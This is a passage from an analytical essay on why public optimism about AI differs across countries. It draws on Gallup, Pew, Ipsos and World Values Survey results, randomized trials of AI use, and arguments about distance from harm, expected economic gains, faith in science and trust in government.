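Gallup calls this combination the "Paradox of the Worried West", but heavy use and worry do not always go together. The three countries with the most daily users, Singapore, Israel and China, are all outside the worried group. Daily use in the United States, the most worried country, is only six points above the average for the 30 countries outside the group. Other measures of use show a similar pattern. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses data from the company's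 own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had recently used generative AI. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore, both fairly hopeful countries, but 48.4% in worried Ireland. Use of Claude also rises with national income, whether the richer countries are hopeful or worried.

Diego-Rosell said worry about AI appeared to be "a uniquely Western phenomenon", but noted that he had not seen results from Germany or France. The pattern may be narrower, since five of the seven worried countries are mainly English-speaking, English is an official language in Malta, and most Dutch people speak it well. YouGov and the Pew Research Center both found Germans and the French less negative than people in English-speaking countries. If Gallup finds the same, the name "worried West" will be too broad.

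The Dutch result also depends on the question asked. The Dutch ranked second for worry in Gallup's survey but were among the less concerned Europeans in Pew's, which includes a middle option for people with mixed feelings.

### Hopeful users in gloomy countries

Within most countries, people who often use AI trust it more and worry about it less. The table shows the share of adults aware of AI who said it worried them, according to Antipov's account of the Gallup results.

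| Country | Use AI daily | Use AI less often | Have never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Trust rises more steadily with use. In the United States, 45% of daily users trust AI's accuracy completely or a lot, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of people who use it less often and 8% of people who have never used it. RedUSERS reports larger gaps in Bulgaria, where the figures are 82% for the most frequent users and 14% for non-users, and in China, where they are 74% and 30%.

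It may seem odd that users are more positive than non-users while some high-use countries are less positive than low-use ones, but the two patterns can easily occur together. Suppose a country has a share *u* of people who use AI. If *n* is the percentage of non-users who are positive about AI, and users are *d* points more positive than that, the national figure is

$$P = n + u\,d$$

In country A, 70% of people use AI, and 45% of users and 25% of non-users are positive about it, so the national figure is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 25 = 39%. In country B, 20% use AI, and 80% of users and 60% of non-users are positive, so the national figure is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64%. Users are 20 points more positive than non-users in both countries, but country A, where more people use AI, is 25 points less positive overall.

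The whole gap comes from the 35-point difference between the two countries' non-users, which is the same between their users. The difference in use narrows the gap. If using AI really caused the 20-point difference between users and non-users, and use in country A fell to 20%, only 29% of its people would be positive and the gap would widen to 35 points. A researcher who pooled equal samples from both countries would find that 53% of users and 50% of non-users were positive, and might wrongly conclude that use hardly matters.

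The Gallup results look much like this example. Americans who use AI daily are about as worried about it as Canadians who have never used it, and Chinese people who have never used it trust it slightly more than Americans who use it every week. These countries differ because of something that affects users and non-users alike, and its effect is much larger than that of using AI.

Even if daily use reduces worry, it would have little effect on the national figures. If daily use in the United States rose from 23% to Singapore's 46%, worry would fall by one to three points from 74%, because American daily users are between 6 and 12 points less worried than other Americans. Americans would still be the most worried public in the survey. The same calculation for Canada gives a fall of about three points.

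Occasional users are the most worried group in both countries, ahead even of people who have never tried AI, so worry doesn't fall steadily as use increases. Occasional users may have seen enough of AI to take the threat seriously without getting much benefit from it, or people who already disliked AI may have tried it a few times and stopped.

Daily users may also be calm about AI in general but worried about their jobs. Gil cites another Gallup survey in which American workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as others to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. This result agrees with what Hartley and colleagues found among heavier users, and with the distance explanation.

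Singapore does not fit that argument well. Gil notes that the International Monetary Fund considers 77% of Singapore's workers highly exposed to AI, well above the average for advanced economies. People in Singapore use AI more than people anywhere else Gallup surveyed, and over 80% of those aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives.

### What happens when people try AI

Surveys can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are quicker to use it. Diego-Rosell called this "the biggest unanswered question". An experiment can answer it by giving an AI tool to people chosen at random, so that those with and without the tool don't differ beforehand in how they feel about technology.

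In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own lines of work, such as press releases and short reports, and introduced half of them to ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time on average, and graders rated their work 18% higher. They became both more excited and more concerned about AI, but only temporarily. Two months later, they were still 1.6 times as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their real jobs.

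The rise in both feelings makes sense, because a person who watches a chatbot do half an hour's work in a minute learns that it can help her and could replace her. So someone can keep using AI without becoming more optimistic about it. But fear for one's job doesn't always rise, as the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues showed.

AI can make work more pleasant. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. Among those working alone, employees with AI reported about 0.46 standard deviations more enthusiasm and energy, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile of those working without it. But the experiment lasted a day, and employees reported how they felt while working, not how they expected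 AI to affect society.

People can also enjoy a tool that isn't helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so we can infer little from the slowdown about today's programmers. The misjudgement matters more here because it makes users' goodwill weak evidence of how much they have gained.

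These trials took place in rich countries or used mostly Western professionals. Researchers have also run trials in poorer countries, but have usually measured work rather than opinions. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan small-business owners and gave some of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser had no effect on average, because owners who were already doing well gained about 15% while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and newer agents became less likely to quit.

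If the Kenyan result is typical, wider use could divide opinion within a country instead of raising it, since some people would have good reason to be disappointed. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving AI to people in a poorer country changes their answer to a general question about it. An inexpensive way to test this would be to add a question like Pew's to a trial that is already running and ask it again six months later.

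### Hearing about AI and understanding it

In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, a median of 34% of people across the countries surveyed had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. Awareness rises strongly with national income, and people in richer countries are also slightly more concerned. Within countries, the relationship seems to reverse. Less educated people are more concerned, and South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were 20 percentage points more likely to be mainly excited than those who had heard a little.

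As with use, greater awareness should therefore make rich countries more hopeful, so something else must be offsetting this. About half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of Indians. If hearing a lot made people everywhere 20 percentage points more likely to be excited, as the difference in South Korea suggests, Japan should be about seven points ahead of India, but 16% were mainly excited in both countries. The Korean difference may be unusually large, and a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Even so, a lack of awareness doesn't look like a good explanation for hope in poorer countries, since people there who know more about AI would probably be even more excited.

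In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that people who understand less about AI are usually more willing to use it. They first ran four surveys, which showed that most people expect the reverse. They then compared countries and ran six more studies of individuals, measuring literacy with test questions about AI rather than asking people to rate their own knowledge. The choice of measure can matter because people in emerging economies rated their own AI literacy higher in Melbourne Business School's survey.

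Tully and colleagues used Ipsos data from 27 countries and found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with lower AI literacy. This comparison is the weakest part of their evidence. Ipsos' samples in many poorer countries aren't representative, and AI literacy presumably rises with income, so, like job exposure, it is hard to separate from other differences between rich and poor countries.

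Tully and colleagues' studies of individuals avoid these problems. In one, American students with lower AI literacy were more likely to use AI for their assignments. People with less literacy also tended to consider AI less capable and less ethical, and to be more afraid of what it might do to humanity, so a higher opinion of AI doesn't explain their greater use of it.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. A chatbot's poem astonishes someone who believes only a person with feelings could write one. Someone who knows the chatbot predicts likely words from patterns in a huge amount of text may be impressed but is less likely to feel awe. In the studies, seeing AI as magical statistically accounted for the link between low AI literacy and willingness to use it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it,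 because people who already want to use AI may be more inclined to call it magical.

A second test is more persuasive. If awe is the cause, the link should appear only for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as giving emotional support. Tully and colleagues found this, and for tasks such as analysing test results the pattern reversed, so that more literate people were more receptive. This could also reconcile their findings with *Adopting AI* (Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and colleagues, 2023), which found that Americans who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of driverless cars, automated surgery and automated cyber defence, though not of autonomous weapons. Driving a car or blocking a hacker may not feel like a uniquely human task, so people have less awe to lose as they learn about AI. However, people were less supportive of AI that would take over things they were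 used to doing themselves.

Another difference is that Pew asked how much people had heard about AI and whether it concerned them, while Tully's team measured how well people understood AI and how willing they were to use it. A student who knows nothing about language models can worry that AI will harm humanity and still hand in an essay that a chatbot wrote. She would count as concerned in Pew's survey and as receptive in Tully's, so "people who know less are more optimistic about AI" would be a poor summary of the research on literacy.

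The idea of magic might help explain why people in poorer countries are so willing to try AI, but it is less useful for explaining why they are hopeful about its effects. The results from the Philippines at least don't contradict it, because the ISSP asked about surgery and driving, which people may not think of as requiring empathy or imagination. A better test would be to ask people in rich and poor countries about a range of tasks and see whether the income gradient is steeper for counselling and storytelling than for sorting data.

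### Telling people about the risks

If distance from AI's harms makes people hopeful about it, telling them about those harms should make them less hopeful. Experiments have found that it does, but usually not by much.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of distance in time. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and gave some of them an expert forecast that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to automation but had little effect on when they expected the losses or which government policies they supported. Respondents may have doubted the forecasts, or they may have heard so many predictions about AI that one more made little difference. The second explanation would apply less in countries where many people have heard nothing about AI, so the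 American result could understate the effect there.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) studied a wider range of harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms, which was higher throughout. Bad news about AI seems to add to existing worries instead of replacing them, so a public that hears about several dangers could become steadily more worried.

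Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities Among Workers*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and told some of them how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their job. Those workers revised their beliefs and plans, but few more of them went on to use it. In Noy and Zhang's trial, by contrast, people who had tried ChatGPT kept using it. Trying AI seems to change what people do more than reading about it does, though neither has been shown to change optimism for long.

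Most information experiments measure opinions a few minutes after people read something, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. Research on other topics suggests it can. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that a single opinion article moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that some of the effect remained a month later. If articles about AI work similarly, years of gloomy coverage could make a country noticeably more pessimistic about it.

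Gil suggests that headlines about lost jobs, AI systems going rogue and power-hungry data centres have hurt AI's image in the West. Headlines could explain differences between countries only if coverage is more negative in the more worried ones, and few researchers have measured this. Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer found in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2022) that discussion of AI on the *People's Daily* website and the social media platform WeChat was mostly positive, with little criticism. That fits Chinese optimism about AI, but the government influences the news and may also make people cautious about what they tell pollsters.

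British coverage fits less well. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about companies' products, announcements and research, which doesn't suggest a press campaign against AI. But their articles were from 2018, and coverage may have become much more negative since ChatGPT came out. A fair test would rate articles from the same months in Britain, Germany, India and Brazil on a common scale and check whether concern rose most where coverage became more negative.

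## Economic expectations, faith in science and trust in government

People in poorer countries may be hopeful about AI because they have more to gain from it. If so, someone could know AI's harms well, live close to them, and still be optimistic because the benefits look bigger.

### More to gain where experts are scarce

A chatbot's value to someone depends on what she would have used instead. If *q* is the quality of the advice she gets, her gain is

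$$\text{gain} = \max(0,\; q_{\text{AI}} - q_{\text{alternative}})$$

Suppose AI gives medical advice worth 60 on a scale of 100. A Londoner whose doctor gives advice worth 75 gains nothing, except perhaps a quicker answer. A Nigerian villager who would otherwise rely on a market medicine seller's advice, worth 30, gains 30 points. Nigeria has roughly one doctor for every 2,500 people, while Germany has one for about every 220. Teachers are scarce too, and UNESCO estimated in 2024 that sub-Saharan Africa would need 15 million more by 2030.

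Early trials suggest that some of these gains are real. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues offered Nigerian secondary school students six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than a comparison group that got no extra lessons. The additional hours probably account for part of the difference. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients didn't report clearly better recoveries. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, helped run the study.

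Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, gives a reason to expect something similar for whole economies. In *The Next Convergence* (2011), he argued that poor countries can grow much faster than rich ones because they can import knowledge that others spent decades producing. In "The Coming AI Economic Revolution" (2023), he and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued that AI could reverse a long slowdown in productivity growth. Together, these arguments suggest that AI could be an unusually cheap way to import knowledge. For example, a small firm in Dhaka that can't afford a lawyer or an accountant can get some of the help they would provide for the price of a phone plan.

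But Spence also warned, in "Labor's Digital Displacement" (2014), that machines could replace the cheap factory labour that had lifted many countries out of poverty. If that happened, the firm in Dhaka might lose its foreign customers even if it got legal help from AI.

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, argues in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that pessimism about technology is a privilege of people who can manage well enough without it, and that young people in the global South have good reasons for their optimism. A young woman in a small Indian town may find it hard to study, earn money or meet anyone without her family's permission, and a phone helps with all three. Arora's argument doesn't require harm to be far away, since the same woman may know a lot about online harassment and still think the phone is worth it. Her evidence comes largely from fieldwork,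 which is a good way to learn people's reasons but not to measure how common they are.

The 2026 survey that Stuff described, of 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries, also found that respondents emphasized opportunity. That is about 186 people per country, so even with random sampling, the margin of error for a single country would be around seven percentage points. The survey also can't separate the effect of living in a poorer country from the effect of being young, because younger adults are more enthusiastic about AI in rich countries too.

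Economists don't generally expect poorer countries to gain the most from AI. In *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Rich countries have more work that AI can do, and better access to the computers and data it needs. AI's advice is also less useful where supplies are short. For example, a chatbot can tell a woman with diabetes that she needs insulin, but she may not be able to get any.

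This doesn't refute the argument from expected gain, because people probably compare AI's benefits with their own lives rather than with growth forecasts for Germany. A bigger problem for the argument is that scarcity doesn't predict excitement very well. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, Kenyans were less excited about AI than Swedes, even though Sweden has many times more doctors per person.

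### Does excitement follow economic hopes?

Ipsos concludes in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". The most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people expect AI to help their economy.

The link may be circular, because both answers are about AI. Someone who likes AI will tend to say that it is exciting and that it will be good for the economy, whichever feeling came first. Suppose each country's average answer to either question is the sum of a general feeling about AI, with variance *G*, and something specific to that question, with variance *S*. The correlation between the two answers is then

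$$r = \frac{G}{G + S}$$

If the general feeling has twice the variance of the specific part, the correlation is 0.67, even though economic hopes have no effect on excitement. Respondents who tend to agree with any survey statement would raise the correlation further.

A better test would use a question about the economy that doesn't mention AI. In 2024, Pew asked people in 36 countries whether children there would grow up to be better or worse off financially than their parents. A median of 57% said worse off, including 74% of Americans and 81% of the French. If pessimism about the economy made people pessimistic about AI, the French should be at least as negative about AI as Americans, but both Pew and YouGov found them less negative.

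Past economic growth explains concern about AI somewhat better, at least in Europe. Concern is high in Italy and Greece and much lower in Hungary, although Hungary is the poorest of the three. Income per person has grown by about a third in Hungary since 2007, but it has barely changed in Italy and is still well below its 2007 level in Greece. People who have seen their economy improve may expect new technology to improve it further. But American incomes have also grown a good deal since 2007, and Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world.

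*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey to measure expected benefits directly. It is also the source of the Melbourne Business School findings on emerging economies. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The respondents came from online panels, so part of that 18-point gap probably comes from who was in them.

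Gillespie's team considers four routes to trusting AI: knowing about it, expecting benefits from it, seeing little risk in it, and having confidence in the institutions around it. Benjamin Grayzel reanalysed the data and found that AI literacy only weakly predicted favourable views, with a correlation of 0.11, accounting for about 1% of the variation. Expecting to benefit personally was a stronger predictor.

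Grayzel's result counts against the idea that hope about AI comes mainly from knowing a lot or a little about it. It is weaker evidence that expected benefits cause hope, because "AI will help me" is already a favourable opinion of AI. To test whether they do, researchers could tell a random half of respondents about a tutoring programme that will soon reach their district, then ask everyone a general question about AI that mentions neither schools nor money.

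### Fewer jobs and wider gaps

In its 2026 survey, Pew asked respondents whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. Across 37 countries, a median of 46% said fewer, 9% said more, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure, according to TechSpot. South Korea and Australia had the highest shares expecting fewer jobs, at 76% each, followed by the United States at 71%. АПН reports the same three figures, as well as 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and Britain, and 60% in France.

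The American figure also fits the age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), where the share ranges from 63% of people aged 65 and over to 74% of those aged 30 to 49.

In Nigeria, 27% expected AI to lead to more jobs, 26% expected fewer, and 47% chose neither. If Pew interviewed about 1,000 people there, the margin of error on the difference between the first two figures is about 4.5 points, so they are effectively tied. Nigerians were less convinced than people elsewhere that AI will destroy jobs, but most didn't expect it to create any.

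Uncertainty explains part of the gap between rich and middle-income countries. TechSpot reports that many Thais and Filipinos chose "not sure", and that within many middle-income countries richer and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because others were less certain. The distance explanation predicts much the same pattern, since educated people hold more of the jobs that AI could do. One can tell the two explanations apart by comparing only people who expect the number of jobs to rise or fall. The medians suggest that about five of them expect fewer jobs for each one who expects more, while in Nigeria the ratio is about one to one, a difference that uncertainty can't explain.

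Pew asked people what they expected to happen, while the ISSP asked about their worries. People can worry about something without being sure that it will happen, which may explain why Filipinos' answers to Pew look odd beside those they gave in the ISSP, where they were the most worried about jobs.

Within countries, too, expecting AI to eliminate jobs does not always go with a more negative view of it. According to The News International, Pew researcher Moira Fagan said that people who have heard more about AI are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. Yet in Pew's 2025 survey, South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were also more excited about it. In Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, people aged 18 to 34 are more afraid of job losses than older people are, although in most countries young adults are less concerned about AI in general.

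People are even more pessimistic about inequality. In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to АПН. The share expecting a wider gap was 54% in South Korea, 52% in Australia and 46% in the United States. In most countries no more than 10% expected a narrower gap, and the highest share was only 24%, in Pakistan.

So if expected gains explain optimism in poorer countries, most people there can't be hoping that AI will make their society more equal. They may expect to do well themselves, or think that everyone will be better off even if the rich gain most. A shop owner in Lagos could reasonably welcome a tool that raises her income by 10%, even if it raises a billionaire's by 50%.

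### South Korea

South Koreans and Australians expect AI to do the same amount of economic damage, but South Koreans are much less worried about AI in general. The table combines 2026 figures reported by TechSpot and АПН. Its last column subtracts the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI from the share who expect fewer jobs. The result is the smallest possible share who expect fewer jobs but are not mainly concerned about AI.

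| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | Mainly concerned about AI | Expect fewer jobs but not mainly concerned (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | At most about 21% | 55% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% | 23% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% | 19% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% | 11% |

The Korean figure for concern is an upper limit, because АПН reports that 21% of Koreans were mainly excited and that excitement was more common than concern. If TechSpot is right that excitement was not more common, the figure for concern would be slightly higher.

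At least half of South Koreans therefore seem to think that AI will cut jobs, but are not more concerned than excited about AI. This counts against a simple version of the distance explanation, in which people turn against AI once they see it as a threat to work, and a simple version of the economic explanation, in which people like AI when they expect it to create jobs.

One possible reason is that people worry less about job losses when their country is running out of workers. South Korean women have about 0.75 children each on average, and the national statistics office projects that the working-age population will fall by more than half between 2022 and 2072. But Italians also have few children, and in 2025 half of them were mainly concerned about AI.

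South Koreans may also expect their country to profit from AI. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's supply of the memory chips that AI systems need, so an AI boom raises Korean exports. A South Korean could then expect the country to get richer, some workers to lose their jobs, and the owners of chip companies to take most of the gains. Those expectations would fit all of the Korean answers, including the one about inequality. Researchers could easily check this by asking Koreans separately about the national economy, jobs and their own income.

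Counting people who are equally concerned and excited together with those who are mainly concerned narrows the contrast. In 2025, 77% of South Koreans and 87% of Australians were at least as concerned as excited, a gap of 10 points, compared with 33 points for the mainly concerned alone. A defender of the distance explanation could therefore argue that South Koreans' fear about jobs appears in the middle answer, but would still have to explain why the same forecast leaves most South Koreans ambivalent and most Australians mainly concerned.

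### Faith in science

People who think science and technology make the world better tend to think the same of AI. Flanders and Nungsari tested how widely this holds, using provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. Of the 33,803 who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. Another 4,730 said they had never heard of AI.

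Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict whether a person called AI good or bad from their answers to 287 other questions, on subjects such as religion, income, immigration and confidence in the press. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. The researchers tested it on people whose answers weren't used in training. Given one randomly chosen person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model gave the first a higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

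The question about science and technology contributed far more to these predictions than any other. When the researchers trained a separate model for each country, this question ranked among the ten most useful at least once in all 24 countries, and consistently in 20. No other question ranked there nearly as often. Removing the science and technology question from the main model only lowered the 77% to 75%, because other answers contain some of the same information.

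General values are much less useful for predicting who likes AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists", who are liberal about private life and have little confidence in institutions. In three other religious groups, about 60% called AI good, so religion doesn't divide supporters from opponents. Differences between the eleven groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers.

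Faith in science strongly predicts optimism about AI, but it may not cause it. A cheerful temperament could produce both. People might also have AI in mind when they judge science and technology, since it is the technology they hear most about. The possibility that matters most for the distance explanation is that harm from AI lowers both. A translator who loses her work to software may lose faith in technology as a whole, and then say that both science and AI make the world worse. Controlling for faith in science would then hide a real effect of harm.

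To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the same people's faith in science before and after AI reaches their workplace, but the World Values Survey interviewed each person only once. Flanders and Nungsari describe their results as associations and their analysis as exploratory.

Faith in science is also a poor explanation for differences between countries, though it may help explain differences of opinion within some of them. The researchers divided the 24 countries into three groups with similar values. The group with the least faith in science, made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, had the highest share of people calling AI good, at 65.7%. Within that group, the researchers found no clear evidence that people with more faith in science were more favourable to AI. In a group of ten mostly rich countries that includes Canada, Japan and Sweden, each one-standard-deviation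 increase in faith in science was associated with a 14-point higher chance of calling AI good.

Enthusiasm in those four countries looks higher partly because the figures exclude people who had never heard of AI. With them included, about 54% of people in the four countries called AI good, compared with 57% in the ten mostly rich countries. In Gallup's 2026 survey, Egyptians and Bangladeshis were also slightly less hopeful than Americans about what AI would do for their country. Perhaps some of them expect AI to be good for humanity but to leave their own country behind.

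The same data show hardly any income gradient. Ten countries, all rich except Thailand, averaged 61.0% favourable. The other 14, all middle-income, averaged 59.7% when the averages of their two groups are weighted by number of countries. When people who had never heard of AI are included, the middle-income figure falls to about 51%, six points below that of the richer countries. On whether AI is good for humanity, the data therefore show little extra optimism in middle-income countries that distance or anything else could explain.

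### Two ways trust could matter

People who trust the government may welcome AI because they expect officials to keep it under control. Flanders and Nungsari call this the "stewardship pathway". They contrast it with the substitution pathway, in which distrust of officials makes AI attractive. The Albanian government appealed to such distrust in September 2025 when it named an AI system called Diella as a minister and gave it the job of making public contracts free of corruption.

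Different pathways could apply to different people. If trust made half the population 20 points more favourable and the other half 20 points less favourable, a survey would show no link between trust and optimism, even though trust affected everyone's view.

Most of the evidence on whole countries favours stewardship. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of people on average had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The table compares this trust with net sentiment in the same survey.

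| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | Net sentiment about AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | −3 |
| Indonesia | 74% | −18 |
| Israel | 72% | +8 |
| Nigeria | 46% | −4 |
| United States | 44% | −40 |
| Greece | 22% | −37 |

The rank correlation is about 0.66, but this is suggestive at best because it covers only six countries, several of them chosen for their unusually high or low trust. Greece fits the substitution pathway particularly poorly. Under that pathway, Greeks' very low faith in their regulators should make them keen to let machines take over, but they are among the people most worried about AI.

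Stewardship fits Nigeria less well, since Nigerians are fairly hopeful about AI even though fewer than half trust their own country to regulate it. They might be hoping for substitution. They might also expect other countries to regulate AI, since most of them trust the United States and China to do so.

Singapore offers the clearest support for the idea that people are more hopeful about AI when they trust their government to manage it. In Ipsos' 2025 data, as Stanford HAI presents them, about 80% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with about 30% of Americans. Ipsos gives an average of 54% across 30 countries. Singaporeans are hopeful about AI even though their jobs are highly exposed to it. Their government has also given them practical reasons for hope, such as a training credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars for every citizen aged 40 or over. But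 Singapore has also had decades of fast growth, so its people could be hopeful because they expect AI to bring economic gains.

China also appears to fit this pattern. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and trust in institutions was also far higher in China. But people in China may overstate their trust in the state to pollsters. If they also overstate their hopes for AI, the two answers will agree for reasons unrelated to stewardship.

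South Korea is an exception here as well. In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 37% of South Koreans had high or moderately high trust in their national government, slightly below the 39% average for its members. South Koreans' calm about AI therefore doesn't seem to come from unusually high trust in government.

Pew found that, within countries, people more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. That fits stewardship. But the question is partly about AI, so the answers could be circular in the same way as Ipsos', because people who think AI is harmless will think it easy to regulate.

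Trust in AI regulation also seems to depend heavily on politics. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI in March 2025, when a Republican was president, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trust in foreign powers to regulate AI likewise follows people's general opinion of those powers, since few people in countries such as Sri Lanka or Pakistan can have compared Chinese and European AI law. Fagan told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries, and The News International reports that in seven such countries a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI in 2026, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union.

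The American figures allow a rough test. If trusting one's country to regulate AI lowered a person's chance of being mainly concerned by 20 points, Republicans, who are 18 points more likely to have that trust, should be about 3.6 points less likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. Pew found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned. The margin of error on that difference is about three points, so the result is weak evidence against an effect of that size but doesn't rule it out. Even an effect that large would explain only 9 points of the 31-point gap in concern between India and the United States.

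Flanders and Nungsari have many questions about confidence in institutions in general, which avoid the circularity. In two of the three groups of countries, people who saw institutions as competent and honest were more likely to call AI good, once the researchers accounted for other values. But in the model that used all 287 questions, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots have could shift the prediction towards an unfavourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari say they can't identify the pathway behind either result, because the survey didn't ask whether people want AI to replace any institution.

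Other studies come closer to testing whether people turn to AI as a substitute for humans they distrust. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, 54% trusted AI not to discriminate against people, while 45% trusted other people not to. In an experiment on content moderation that Flanders and Nungsari cite, Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar (2024) found that people who distrusted humans had more trust in an AI moderator. In its 2021 *European Tech Insights* survey, IE University in Madrid asked respondents whether they would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. The idea had the support of 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while most Dutch and German respondents opposed it. Southern Europeans trust their politicians less, so this is the pattern we would expect from substitution.

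But Italians are also among the people most concerned about AI in Pew's surveys. People can evidently want an algorithm to replace a politician without being very optimistic about AI, if their opinion of the politician is low enough. Support for algorithms in parliament was highest in China (75%), where people report a great deal of trust in their government. Substitution seems to affect what people would let AI do more than how they feel about AI overall.

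A change of government would give researchers a better test of stewardship, because it changes people's trust in the state without changing their jobs, their schooling or the AI on their phones. If a Democrat wins the American presidency in 2028, Democrats' trust in federal regulators should rise and Republicans' should fall. Pollsters could interview the same people before and after the election to see whether their optimism about AI changes with their trust.

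## Whether optimism falls as AI spreads

If people are hopeful about AI because its harms are far away, they should become less hopeful as those harms arrive. Testing this requires surveys of the same countries at different times, ideally starting before ChatGPT's release.

### Why change is a better test

A country's language and survey habits mostly stay the same from year to year. If a translation adds five points to concern in Brazil, it adds them in both 2021 and 2026, so it doesn't affect the change between the two. A simple model shows why:

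$$W_{it} = a_i + c_t + b\,D_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here *W* is the share of people in country *i* who are worried in year *t*, *a* covers everything permanent about the country, *c* covers whatever moves all countries alike that year, *D* is how near people are to AI's harms, and *e* is everything else. Subtracting an earlier year from a later one removes *a*:

$$\Delta W_i = \Delta c + b\,\Delta D_i + \Delta e_i$$

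If the distance explanation is right, *b* is positive.

Things other than AI can still change between surveys, such as a switch from online to phone interviews or a recession that makes people gloomier about everything. News is a harder problem. If reports of layoffs in California frighten people everywhere equally, *c* absorbs the effect, and nearness looks unimportant even though real layoffs caused the fear. If the reports mostly frighten people in rich English-speaking countries, nearness looks more important than it is.

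A change in optimism is also measured less precisely than its level at one time. The margin of error is about 3 points for a survey of 1,000 people and about 4.4 points for the difference between two such surveys.

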